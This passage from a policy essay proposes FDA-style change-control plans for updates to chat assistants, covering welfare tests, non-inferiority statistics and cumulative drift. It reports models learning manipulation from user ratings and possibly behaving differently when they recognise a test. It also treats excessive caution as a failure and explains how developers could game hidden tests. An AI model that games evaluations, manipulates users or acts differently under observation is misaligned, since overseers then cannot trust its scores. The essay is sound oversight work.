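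| Less computing per answer by default | Permitted if tests are passed | Faster answers may be less careful |
| Memory switched on for the first time | Re-review required | The baseline tests did not include personal histories |
| New reward signal from user ratings | Re-review required | It rewards the model for pleasing users |
| Router that keeps learning from users' preferences | Re-review required | Behavior can change between tests |
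| New base model | Re-review required | Too much changes at once |
| Looser test or revised specification | Re-review required | It moves the boundary itself |

Safety fixes appear twice because the label covers very different kinds of work. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to recognize signs of emotional distress, with advice from mental health experts, and changed its routing to match. The FDA's draft guidance generally excludes safety repairs from plans, but applying that rule here would leave people exposed to a known fault while the developer waited for a review. Exempting everything called a safety fix from testing would be just as unwise, because the developer chooses the label.

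The developer should at least run the tests before releasing a new system prompt, even if the change looks minor. Pulipaka and colleagues removed most of GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy with a prompt alone, and in January 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone. The tests are automatic and should delay the release by only about a day.

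OpenAI's changes to thinking time show why computing belongs on the list. The company describes these changes as a search for the best balance between quality and speed. In January 2026 it shortened the default time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on an answer because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. That preference is reasonable, but users may not notice when a faster answer leaves something out. A plan would require evidence that the faster version was no worse for users.

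Memory and user ratings differ from the changes in the middle class because their effects continue after release. A ratings signal that does little harm in its first month remains part of training in every later update. The reviewer therefore has to decide whether to allow the signal at all, as well as whether the current version passes its tests. Greatly increasing the weight of an existing ratings signal should count as adding a new one. A reviewer who has approved memory, however, can also approve tests that include it. A later extension, such as OpenAI's decision to allow memories in temporary chats, could then move to the middle class.

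The entry for new base models would be the hardest to enforce. A base model is the product of initial training on text, before the developer adds example answers and ratings. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in the same week of March 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and had moved ordinary chats to GPT-6 by October. A reviewer cannot tell from the version numbers which of these have a new base, so the developer would have to disclose it. If re-review took 142 days, the median for FDA clearance in 2025, the reviewer could still be examining one model when the next arrived, so the entry makes sense only if review is much faster.

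### Adaptation to single users

When a plan allows local changes, the FDA asks what conditions justify them. For an assistant with memory, each user is like a separate hospital. The developer makes an update when it switches memory on, but the notes that accumulate afterwards come from the user's conversations. No plan could require a review of each note, so the plan has to limit what the notes may change.

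OpenAI's rules offer a starting point for listing permitted changes. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, personalization in ChatGPT must never override a principle above the lowest level, "guideline". An assistant may infer from a user's history that she likes short answers, because length is a matter of style. Truthfulness and objectivity rank higher, and only an explicit user instruction can override them. OpenAI says these standards "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". The October 2026 revision added guidance on memory and personalization and changed some defaults, so a plan would have to include this distinction explicitly instead of relying on the company to preserve it.

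In the FDA's terms, a user's language, reading level or profession would justify a local difference, but a user's preference for agreement would not. The assistant may drop the pleasantries if the woman who wants to resign has told it to be blunt. But it still has to ask about her savings, even if it has learned that she returns more often when it takes her side.

A developer can test this by running the same conversations with different invented histories in memory. One user might have no history, another might have argued with every correction, and a third might appear lonely and dependent on the assistant. The assistant's tone may differ between these users, but it should not encourage a harmful plan more often for one user than another. The developer would have to report the results for each history separately, since an average can hide harm to a small minority, as in the experiment by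 Williams and colleagues. Invented histories cannot represent the whole public, and a few pages of notes may not reproduce the effect of a year of conversations.

### The objection from side effects

A list of permitted changes describes what a developer intends to change, but training often changes other things too. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with its specification. A model can also give the right answers during training for the wrong reasons, then behave unexpectedly in new situations. Anthropic writes that even quite narrow training often has broad effects. For example, training Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might teach it to care more about protecting itself than about meeting the person's needs.

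This has happened with a change that would look harmless on any list of permitted changes. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of its answers. Less than a week later, it began withdrawing that version because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Changes that involve no training can also go wrong. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time on January 10, 2026, it unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which users choose for more careful answers. It restored that setting on February 4.

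The objection shows that a list of intended changes cannot by itself limit an assistant's behavior, so a plan must also set limits on measured behavior. Before each update in the middle class, the developer would run the full set of tests, including those unrelated to the update's purpose. A change meant only to shorten answers would still have to pass the test for endorsing harmful plans. If the updated assistant crossed a limit, the update would go to re-review even though the list permitted that kind of change.

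The plan should keep the list even if test results decide whether an update is allowed, because tests cover only a sample of behavior. Published sycophancy tests, for example, often missed the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' models had learned. An outside reviewer who knew that the developer had begun training on user ratings would have reason to look for such harm, even if every score were within its limit. The list therefore helps reviewers identify suspect changes before anyone has seen a bad result. Tests are still needed to catch bad results from changes that nobody suspected, but harm can get past both safeguards if it comes from an ordinary-looking change and appears only in behavior that the tests do not cover.

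The limits may make an assistant too cautious. A developer that trains hard against endorsing harmful plans could produce an assistant that will not endorse good ones, or that answers every personal question with a referral. The tests therefore need to include sensible plans, so that excessive caution also counts as a failure.

### An example to carry forward

In a hypothetical case, a developer registers the January version of its assistant as the baseline and releases an update every month. Each update retrains the same base model on newer data and revises the system prompt, so the plan permits the update if it passes the tests.

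In each test conversation, a user describes a plan that outside experts have judged harmful. One user wants to resign in anger with two months of savings. Another has stopped taking prescribed medication. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* cites a CNN report that GPT-4o told a real user who had done this, "I am so proud of you." The assistant wrongly endorses a plan if it praises the plan or encourages the user to go ahead without raising the main danger.

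The January version endorses harmful plans in 10% of the test conversations, consistent with the earlier example of a baseline that urged caution in 90 out of 100. The reviewer accepted that rate only as a starting point, and the developer is free to lower it. But the developer also compares candidate versions on samples of real users, who come back slightly more often when the assistant takes their side. If one February candidate endorses 11% of the harmful plans and another stays at 10%, the first may well look better in the developer's own figures.

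## Choosing measures of user welfare

A reviewer comparing the two February candidates, at 10% and 11%, needs some reason to think the lower figure is better for users. The reason is clear for a diagnostic device like Fibresolve, because IMVARIA could compare its answers with known diagnoses, most of them supported by surgical tissue. Reviewers have no comparable way to check whether the woman who wants to resign got good advice.

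Expert opinion is the nearest substitute, and the FDA accepts it for some devices. But experts often disagree about what makes a good reply to a troubled person. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning chatbot replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An automated judge's ratings correlated with individual clinicians' ratings at 0.49, but exceeding the clinicians' agreement with each other is not very impressive when that agreement is so low.

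Raters agree more when the question is narrower. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that clinicians who used a detailed scoring guide for suicide risk agreed with one another most of the time. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a test with simulated users who are delusional or distressed, an automated judge's agreement with people was good on whether replies were safe but only fair on whether they were empathetic. A plan can therefore set a workable standard for whether an assistant praised someone for stopping medication, but not for whether the assistant is good for people in general.

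Four kinds of measure are available, and the quickest are the furthest from users' lives:

| Measure | What it captures | Cost | Time to an answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | Behavior in invented conversations | Low once written | About a day | Good behavior in a test may not help real users |
| Classifiers run on real conversations | How often a type of exchange occurs | Moderate, plus a cost in privacy | Days or weeks after release | The conversation rarely shows what the user did next |
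| Users' ratings after a delay | How people judge advice they have lived with | Moderate | Weeks to a year | Many people do not reply, and some never notice the harm |
| Randomized trials | Effects on people | High | Months | The version may be out of service before the results arrive |

### Scripted tests

In a scripted test, a person or a language model plays the user and a judge scores the assistant's replies. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the broadest such tests, with 809 measures drawn from 26 benchmarks. Some measures cover helpful behavior, such as encouraging the user to see friends, and others cover harmful behavior, such as excessive flattery. A language model wrote three scenarios for each measure, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six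 turns and put pressure on the assistant at set points, for example by mentioning a deadline. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether the behavior had occurred.

Across 48,540 conversations with ten models, the assistants showed the helpful behavior 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behavior 53.1% of the time. They did especially badly on some engagement measures, avoiding excessive flattery in 36.7% of the relevant conversations and avoiding invitations to keep talking or come back in only 1.7%. The 1.7% figure may partly reflect strict scoring, since an ordinary offer of further help could count as an invitation. The researchers have similar doubts about a group of measures on intruding into users' planning, where no model ever avoided the harmful behavior. They want to audit the scoring before attributing that result to the models.

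Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, covering 18 of the 809 measures. Their majority verdict matched the automated judge's in 83.3% of cases, but experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the measure in only 20 of 33 assessments.

These checks compare a machine's opinion with experts' opinions, not with what happened to users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant can pass a test of supporting users' independence without making any user more independent. Other recent tests have the same gap. *Lost in Delusion* leaves open whether the replies it scores as unsafe would worsen a real psychosis. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates 42 vulnerable users over long conversations, leaves to later work whether its findings carry over to real people. It is therefore still an assumption that better scores on these tests mean better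 lives for users.

Benchmarks often test models through the API, without the product around them, but this weakness is easier to correct. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) lists seven mental-health benchmarks from 2025, all of which tested models this way. A change plan could require the developer to run the tests on the complete configuration that users get.

### Classifiers run on real conversations

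A developer can also have a language model read real conversations and count those that look harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* with 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They looked for three ways a conversation might leave people less in charge of their own lives. The assistant might confirm false beliefs, make moral judgments for the user, or take over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message the user sends in a romance. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of the three problems.

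Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort the user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. An average over all conversations would therefore mostly reflect how many programmers use the product.

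The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret taking advice do not return to the same chat to report it.

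Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, and in those where users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only where users had already acted, or accepted a judgment, against their own values, often with signs of regret. Users apparently marked the assistant down when they noticed the harm, and people with a false belief usually haven't noticed it.

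This is the best evidence from real use that approval clicks can reward the wrong behavior, but the ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A further test did not find that Anthropic's training pushes Claude in this direction. The researchers used one of the company's preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer, to choose among Claude's replies to 360 difficult prompts, and the share of harmful replies changed little.

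The share of rated conversations with potential for harm also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. This looks like drift, since it came soon after the release of two new Claude models, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed or grown more willing to confide in Claude. A classifier run on real conversations cannot separate a change in the assistant from a change in its users, as a fixed test rerun on stored versions of the assistant can.

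OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

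OpenAI calls these estimates provisional because small differences in method can change them a great deal. Suppose a classifier reads a million conversations, of which 760 are severe. If it catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it will flag 684 real cases and 999 false ones. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as a match.

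OpenAI also reports large improvements after an October 2025 update to GPT-5. It estimates that replies falling short of its standards on emotional reliance dropped by about 80% in real use. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the automated score for emotional reliance rose from 50% for the August version to 97% for the October version. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable replies, a clear but much smaller improvement. The two results don't contradict each other because they use different baselines. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time.

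### Users' ratings after a delay

If people give feedback too soon to know whether advice was good, a developer could ask them later. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) proposes voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires on life satisfaction and questions about the particular decision. The woman who resigned might hear from the developer after three months. The developer would usually have a decision to ask about, because people act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

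Users' first impressions can mislead. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They varied the model's "relationship-seeking", which included simulating emotion and showing personal interest in the user. At the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the more distant ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with the relationship-seeking versions were also sadder when conversations ended, and four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

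Waiting to survey users does not help if the developer asks the wrong question. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. People with the sycophantic chatbot kept rating it as more helpful and understanding than people with the neutral one rated theirs, but they were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). A follow-up that asked only about the chatbot would have favored the sycophantic one and missed this small harm, which a question about friends and family would have detected.

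Many people will also not reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and only 439 of the original 1,182 completed the second survey. If those who fared worst are the least likely to answer, the average will look too good. People defend their past decisions, and some never discover a mistake. Most users who had adopted false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study still held them when the conversation ended. A delayed rating works best for advice with a visible result, such as whether someone found another job.

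### Randomized trials

A randomized trial comes closest to showing how an assistant affects people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known one, a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day, and assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topics. Standard questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

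Participants who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. This does not show that heavy use caused the differences, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group without it, and a holiday or a change of season could explain both declines.

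The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable and do not suggest that every engaging design is harmful. People with the expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day, while the text group spent just over four. For a given amount of use, the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. These advantages faded among people who used the voice longest.

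Trials can also find benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who used an AI well-being tool became slightly less lonely and felt a slightly stronger sense of belonging than a comparison group. Under a plan that counted only harms, a developer would get no credit for an update with benefits like these.

Time is a bigger obstacle than cost to running a trial for every update. With monthly updates, the results of a four-week trial would arrive when the next version was already in service. OpenAI and MIT paid each participant $100, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), or about $98,000 in all, not counting staff time. A large developer could easily afford this.

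Trials are more useful for checking the quick measures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for short-term measures that can predict long-term flourishing, and a trial can test whether a measure does. Ibrahim and colleagues have partly done this for sycophancy. They gave the sycophantic and neutral chatbots the same instructions on tone and varied only how the chatbots responded to the user's views, so the difference in social satisfaction came from the affirmation. A scripted test that counts affirmation therefore measures something that has been shown to affect people, although the effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis. The trial cannot show how much worse off users would be if the rate of harmful endorsements rose from 10% to 11%.

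### How a welfare score can mislead

Once an update's release depends on a score, the developer has a reason to raise that score by any means that works. It may do so without intending to cheat. For example, a company that makes twenty candidate versions and releases the one with the best score will tend to pick one that happened to do well on the particular questions on the test.

Training on the test has a stronger effect. OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, and uses the same guides to teach its models and to track their performance. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it means that a rise from 50% to 97% is mainly evidence that the model has learned OpenAI's guide. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, scores for most categories of prohibited content improved by less than ten percentage points between the same two versions,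 and the score for extremism fell slightly. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish their scenarios and transcripts and suggest that developers feed failures back into training. A developer that did this might well build a better assistant, but its score would no longer be independent evidence of the improvement.

The definition of wrongful endorsement in the running example has a loophole of this kind, because encouragement does not count if the assistant also raises the main danger. After training on the test conversations, the assistant might learn to tell the woman that quitting without savings is risky, then help her write an angry letter that ruins her working relationships. A careless judge would pass that reply because it mentions the danger. It would be safer for the judge to assess what a reasonable reader would think the assistant was advising.

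A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note growing evidence that models can do this, and they could not rule it out in their own results, although they told the simulated users to write casually and checked the conversations for leaked instructions. They also point out that this could make a model look worse as well as better, because some models misbehave in a test as if playing a role. Clinicians rated only 1% of the simulated exchanges in *A clinically validated framework* as clearly artificial, but that doesn't settle the question, because a model may pick up on patterns that people miss.

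Finally, a score can reflect a real improvement while harm grows elsewhere. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, screening out lies about failed bookings led the model to talk users out of booking. In ImpactBench, assistants gave useful health information in 72.9% of the relevant conversations but avoided harmful health behavior, such as overconfident diagnosis, in only 34.9%. Averages hide similar problems. The assistants did slightly better overall with teenagers than with adults, yet they were 20 percentage points less likely to comfort teenagers without using language that encourages dependence. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) warns that common measures for mental-health chatbots, including user satisfaction and ratings of empathy, do not reflect whether the system is clinically safe.

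### Hidden tests, outside scorers and real conversations

An outside reviewer can keep some of the test conversations secret so that the developer cannot train on them. But the assistant runs on the developer's computers, so once the reviewer has sent a test message, the developer could find it in its logs. The reviewer therefore has to replace the secret conversations regularly, and should send them through ordinary accounts so that neither the developer nor the model can easily distinguish them from real use.

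New conversations may be harder or easier than the old ones, so a change in the score might come from the test rather than the update. The plan already requires the developer to keep the baseline version running, so the reviewer can run each new set on both the baseline and the candidate and compare their scores. Outsiders cannot check a secret test, but publishing the scoring rules from the start, and each set of conversations once it is retired, would reduce this problem.

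Outside scoring matters too, even when a model does the scoring. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the ImpactBench conversations, including its own, and the two GPT-5.6 models scored highest. They may have deserved those scores, but a reviewer should not have to wonder whether the judge favored them. *Lost in Delusion* used three different judge models and checked that they led to the same conclusions, a precaution that a plan could easily copy. People should also score a sample, particularly where the judge models disagree.

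Sampling real conversations is the best protection against an assistant that behaves well only in tests, but it intrudes on privacy the most. The relevant conversations are about suicide, illness and failing marriages. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that has language models classify conversations and summarize groups of similar ones, so researchers do not have to read anyone's messages. The summaries were not always accurate. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see how the assistant's advice later affected a user.

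An outside reviewer could supply the classifier and receive only the counts it produces. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions for rating conversations, so other companies could apply the same definitions. The reviewer would still have to trust the developer to run the classifier on a fair sample. Users could instead volunteer their conversations for outside inspection, but those who agree may differ from those who don't, and someone in a crisis is probably less likely to agree. A plan would do best to use both sources and investigate when their results differ.

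### Who decides what counts as welfare

Every score depends on a view of what is good for people. In ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Luna ranks second of ten at avoiding harmful behavior when each conversation counts equally, but fourth when each source benchmark counts equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but a developer free to choose between them after seeing the results would choose the more flattering one. The plan therefore has to fix the weights in advance or, better, set a separate criterion for each harm.

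Experts should have the main say on physical danger, because a doctor knows what happens when someone suddenly stops a medication. They have no such authority over whether a person should value a career above living near her family. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their own values, and they count it as a harm if an assistant substitutes others, even when this is well-intentioned. On that view, an assistant that told every user to be prudent would fail some of them.

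For practical reasons, the list of registered harms should be short. The developer could propose it, relevant experts and a panel of ordinary users could comment, and the reviewer would decide. For example, a plan for quitting a job would enter the test only if nearly all the experts and users consulted considered it harmful given the facts in the script. Leaving out contested cases would mean that much of what affects people's welfare goes unmeasured, but a developer could hardly dismiss a bad result as a difference of opinion.

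### The charge of paternalism

Some users want a warm and agreeable assistant, and they may resent a reviewer who blocks it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Governments don't usually override adults' choices to prevent a harm like the one in the longer trial, which was about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale.

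Welfare tests can also be too paternalistic. In one ImpactBench conversation, a user weighing a job offer in another city grew tired of balanced advice and demanded a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra eventually replied, "Turn down this offer." The test counted this as a failure because the assistant had made the choice for the user, but many people would say it had answered the question.

But a change control plan should limit an assistant's endorsement of users' harmful plans, not its warmth. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that a warmer tone did not change the effect of sycophantic advice. An assistant can sympathize with the woman's anger at her manager and still ask how she will pay the rent. Some protections may not take away anything users care about. OpenAI reports that in everyday chats, its testers had no meaningful preference between replies with and without "safety summaries",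 which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that emerge over time.

People also cannot choose what they do not know about. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot had only just started using it and could not have known how they would feel about their friends three weeks later. An update removes even that choice, because the developer changes the assistant for everyone and seldom announces that it has become more agreeable. A plan would restrict what the company does to its default product, and users could still ask for a gentler or blunter manner.

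Some paternalism remains, because an adult who understands the risks and explicitly asks for encouragement without warnings would not always get it. For a decision about a job, one clear warning should be enough, and the assistant can then help with the letter. For someone who has stopped taking prescribed medication, the assistant should keep withholding praise, because the harm may be severe and the illness may affect the person's judgment. The objection to paternalism is strongest for measures of everyday style, such as pet names or compliments, and a plan could reasonably leave most of these out.

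### Measures for the running example

The developer in the example could register three acceptance criteria and two slower checks:

| Measure | How the plan uses it |
|---|---|
| Share of harmful plans the assistant wrongly endorses (10% for the January version) | Acceptance criterion for every update |
| Share of sensible plans it discourages or will not help with | Acceptance criterion for every update |
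| Share of conversations in which it fosters dependence, for example by belittling the user's friends or claiming to understand the user better than they do | Acceptance criterion for every update |
| Rate of the same behaviors in real conversations | Check after release |
| Randomized trial of the current version against the baseline, asking about decisions and relationships | Yearly check on whether the three criteria still track users' lives |

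The developer would run the registered conversations, and the reviewer would add a hidden set. In both sets, the simulated user would push back for several turns. Results would stay separate for each invented user history, and for teenagers and adults.

The developer should also record engagement, including return visits, session length and approval clicks, and show it to the reviewer. If users also return more often with the February candidate that endorses 11% of harmful plans, the reviewer learns what the company stands to gain from releasing it. A jump in return visits with no change in the welfare measures would be a reason to look for harm the tests missed.

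But engagement should not be an acceptance criterion in either direction. If higher engagement counted in an update's favor, the developer could use it to offset a loss of welfare, a trade the plan exists to prevent. A ceiling on engagement would be just as wrong, because people also return to an assistant that has helped them, and a company should not have to make its product worse to pass. A fall in return visits is also ambiguous. The woman may have stopped coming back because the assistant annoyed her, or because she took its advice and found another job.

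## Setting limits on single updates and on their sum

The developer in the example now has a measure, the share of harmful plans its assistant wrongly endorses. The change control plan must still limit how much an update may raise that share. It cannot require proof of no rise, because no test on a sample can show that two versions are exactly equal. Medical statisticians therefore test a weaker claim, that the new version is at most slightly worse than the old one.

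### The non-inferiority test

IMVARIA used a non-inferiority test when it updated Fibresolve. The tester fixes a margin in advance, runs the old and new versions on n conversations each, and calculates how much worse the new one might plausibly be. If p₀ is the old version's observed rate of wrongful endorsement, p₁ the new version's, and m the margin, the update passes if

(p₁ − p₀) + 1.645 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n] < m

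The first term is the observed worsening, the second allows for chance, and their sum is the upper confidence bound. With the factor 1.645, an update that truly worsens the rate by exactly m has a 5% chance of passing.

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and each version has 50,000 scored conversations. The January version endorses 10% of harmful plans and the February version 11%. Adding 0.32 points to allow for chance puts the upper bound on the increase at 1.32 points, which is below the margin, so the February version passes.

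Releasing an update unless the test finds a statistically significant worsening rewards bad testing, because a smaller or noisier test is less likely to detect one. NHS England's criteria for its summarizing tool partly took this form. With 500 conversations per version, an update that raised the rate from 10% to 13% would escape detection 56% of the time, but it would pass the non-inferiority test only about 2% of the time. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) simulated an update that was slightly too harmful for one of 32 user groups. A "no detected harm" rule released it in 99.7% of trials, and a non-inferiority rule in 2.6%.

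Someone also has to choose the margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes two standards for setting it in drug trials. One preserves part of the existing drug's proven effect, typically at least half, and the other rests on what difference is clinically acceptable. Regulators want the narrower of the two, though companies may prefer a wide margin because it allows a smaller trial. An AI assistant has no equivalent of a placebo, so only the second standard carries over easily. A margin of two percentage points means that of every 100 people who describe a harmful plan, two more get encouragement. If 100,000 people described such plans each week, 2,000 more would get encouragement weekly.

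A test can also pass an update because it measures badly. *Through the looking glass* explains that a superiority trial shows it is sensitive enough when it finds a difference, while a non-inferiority trial has no such internal check. If the automated judge misses half of all wrongful endorsements, a true rise from 10% to 13% is measured as a rise from 5% to 6.5%. The update then passes about 96% of the time, even though the true rise exceeds the margin by one percentage point.

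Mixing up the versions has a similar effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10%. A router that sent some of the new version's test conversations to the old model would likewise make the two versions look more alike than they are.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes guarding against a lenient judge by checking it against a more trusted procedure, such as a panel of people. The check is repeated for every update because an update may change the style of answers in a way that misleads the judge. In a simulation where the judge strongly overrated new versions, an uncorrected test accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten candidates, while the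 corrected test accepted none. With 5,000 samples for each check, the corrected test also rejected about a third of the good updates, but with 20,000 it accepted them all. The simulation involved no actual AI system.

### How small losses add up

A margin limits how much performance one update can lose, but not how much twelve can lose in total. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment passes its trial and becomes the standard for the next one, where another slightly inferior treatment passes.

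Suppose every monthly update in the example truly raises the rate by one point, the tester uses 50,000 independent conversations per version, and the judge makes no mistakes. The table shows each update's chance of passing when the tester compares it with its predecessor, and its chance when the comparison is with the January baseline under a cumulative limit of 3 points.

| Update | True rate | Chance of passing against the previous version (margin 2 points) | Chance of passing against January (limit 3 points) |
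|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Second | 12% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Third | 13% | 99.9% | 5% |
| Fourth | 14% | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Twelfth | 22% | 98.6% | Almost none |

Under the first rule, all twelve updates pass about 94% of the time, and the rate ends at 22%, more than double its starting value. The test is working correctly, since each update is less than 2 points worse than the one before.

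Under the cumulative limit, the third update fails about 95% of the time, because its true loss equals the limit. The assistant's rate then stays at 12%. The developer can still release updates that keep it there, but must repair something before releasing one that raises it. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends a similar remedy, tying margins at least partly to the original drug's trials against placebo.

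The plan still needs the margin for single updates, just as the FDA recommends both comparisons for devices. If the assistant improved to 7% by June, comparing later versions only with the January version would not reveal a return to 10%.

### How many conversations a test needs

Fifty thousand conversations is more than one comparison requires. The number needed depends on how far the true worsening, d, lies below the margin:

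n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (m − d)²

Here p₀ and p₁ are the true rates, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, so an update that should pass does so four times in five. If both rates are 10%, the developer needs about 2,800 conversations per version. If the update is one percentage point worse, the developer needs about 11,600, because the test then has to distinguish a loss of 1 point from a loss of 2. A developer that expects to use part of its allowance therefore has to run a larger test.

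Running the same scripts on both versions reduces these numbers. If nothing has changed overall and the two versions get the same verdict on 95% of scripts, about 770 scripts are enough. Repeating scripts helps much less. A tester who runs 500 scripts 100 times each gets 50,000 conversations, but they are not independent, and the tester may learn little more from them about how the assistant handles new situations than from 500 conversations.

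Even a well-run test sometimes passes an update it should have stopped, and a plan involves many tests. An update exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing. With twelve such updates and independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. This is the worst case, because updates well beyond the margin are much less likely to pass. A developer allowed to resubmit one borderline version on fresh conversations could exploit these errors deliberately, and would have an even chance of passing after about fourteen attempts.

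The simplest protection is to divide the 5% among the year's twelve tests, allowing each a false-pass rate of about 0.4%. This roughly doubles the required sample, to about 5,400 conversations per version if nothing has changed and 22,800 if the update is one point worse, both still below 50,000.

### A comparison of approval policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how bio-creep could arise under the FDA's 2019 proposal. They simulated companies that keep submitting new versions of a diagnostic program and compared six rules for accepting them. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of sensitivity and specificity and neither fell by more than the 5-point margin.

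Four of the policies are crude. "Fixed" never accepts an update, "Blind" accepts all of them, "Reset" compares each update only with the version now in use, and "Baseline" compares each one only with the original. The researchers designed the other two, BAC and BABR, to control how often bad updates are approved over a long series. They count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, which includes a slow decline in which each step looks acceptable.

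BAC ("bad approval count") combines three techniques, one of which is alpha-investing. Alpha-investing gives all the tests a shared allowance for the chance of error. Each test uses part of the allowance, and that part becomes available again once the test drops out of a moving window, here 15 rounds. The allowance was set to permit at most 0.2 bad approvals per window on average.

Group-sequential testing lets the policy analyze the data several times as they accumulate, using a planned share of that test's permitted error each time. A clearly good update can then pass early, while a less obvious one gets more time. Under gate-keeping, the policy tests the update against the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Because the update must pass every comparison, the policy need not divide the permitted error among them.

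BABR also gives the developer more error budget for later tests when an update proves better than the previous "benchmark" version, and that update becomes the new benchmark.

The table shows sensitivity in three of the scenarios, averaged over 50 simulated runs.

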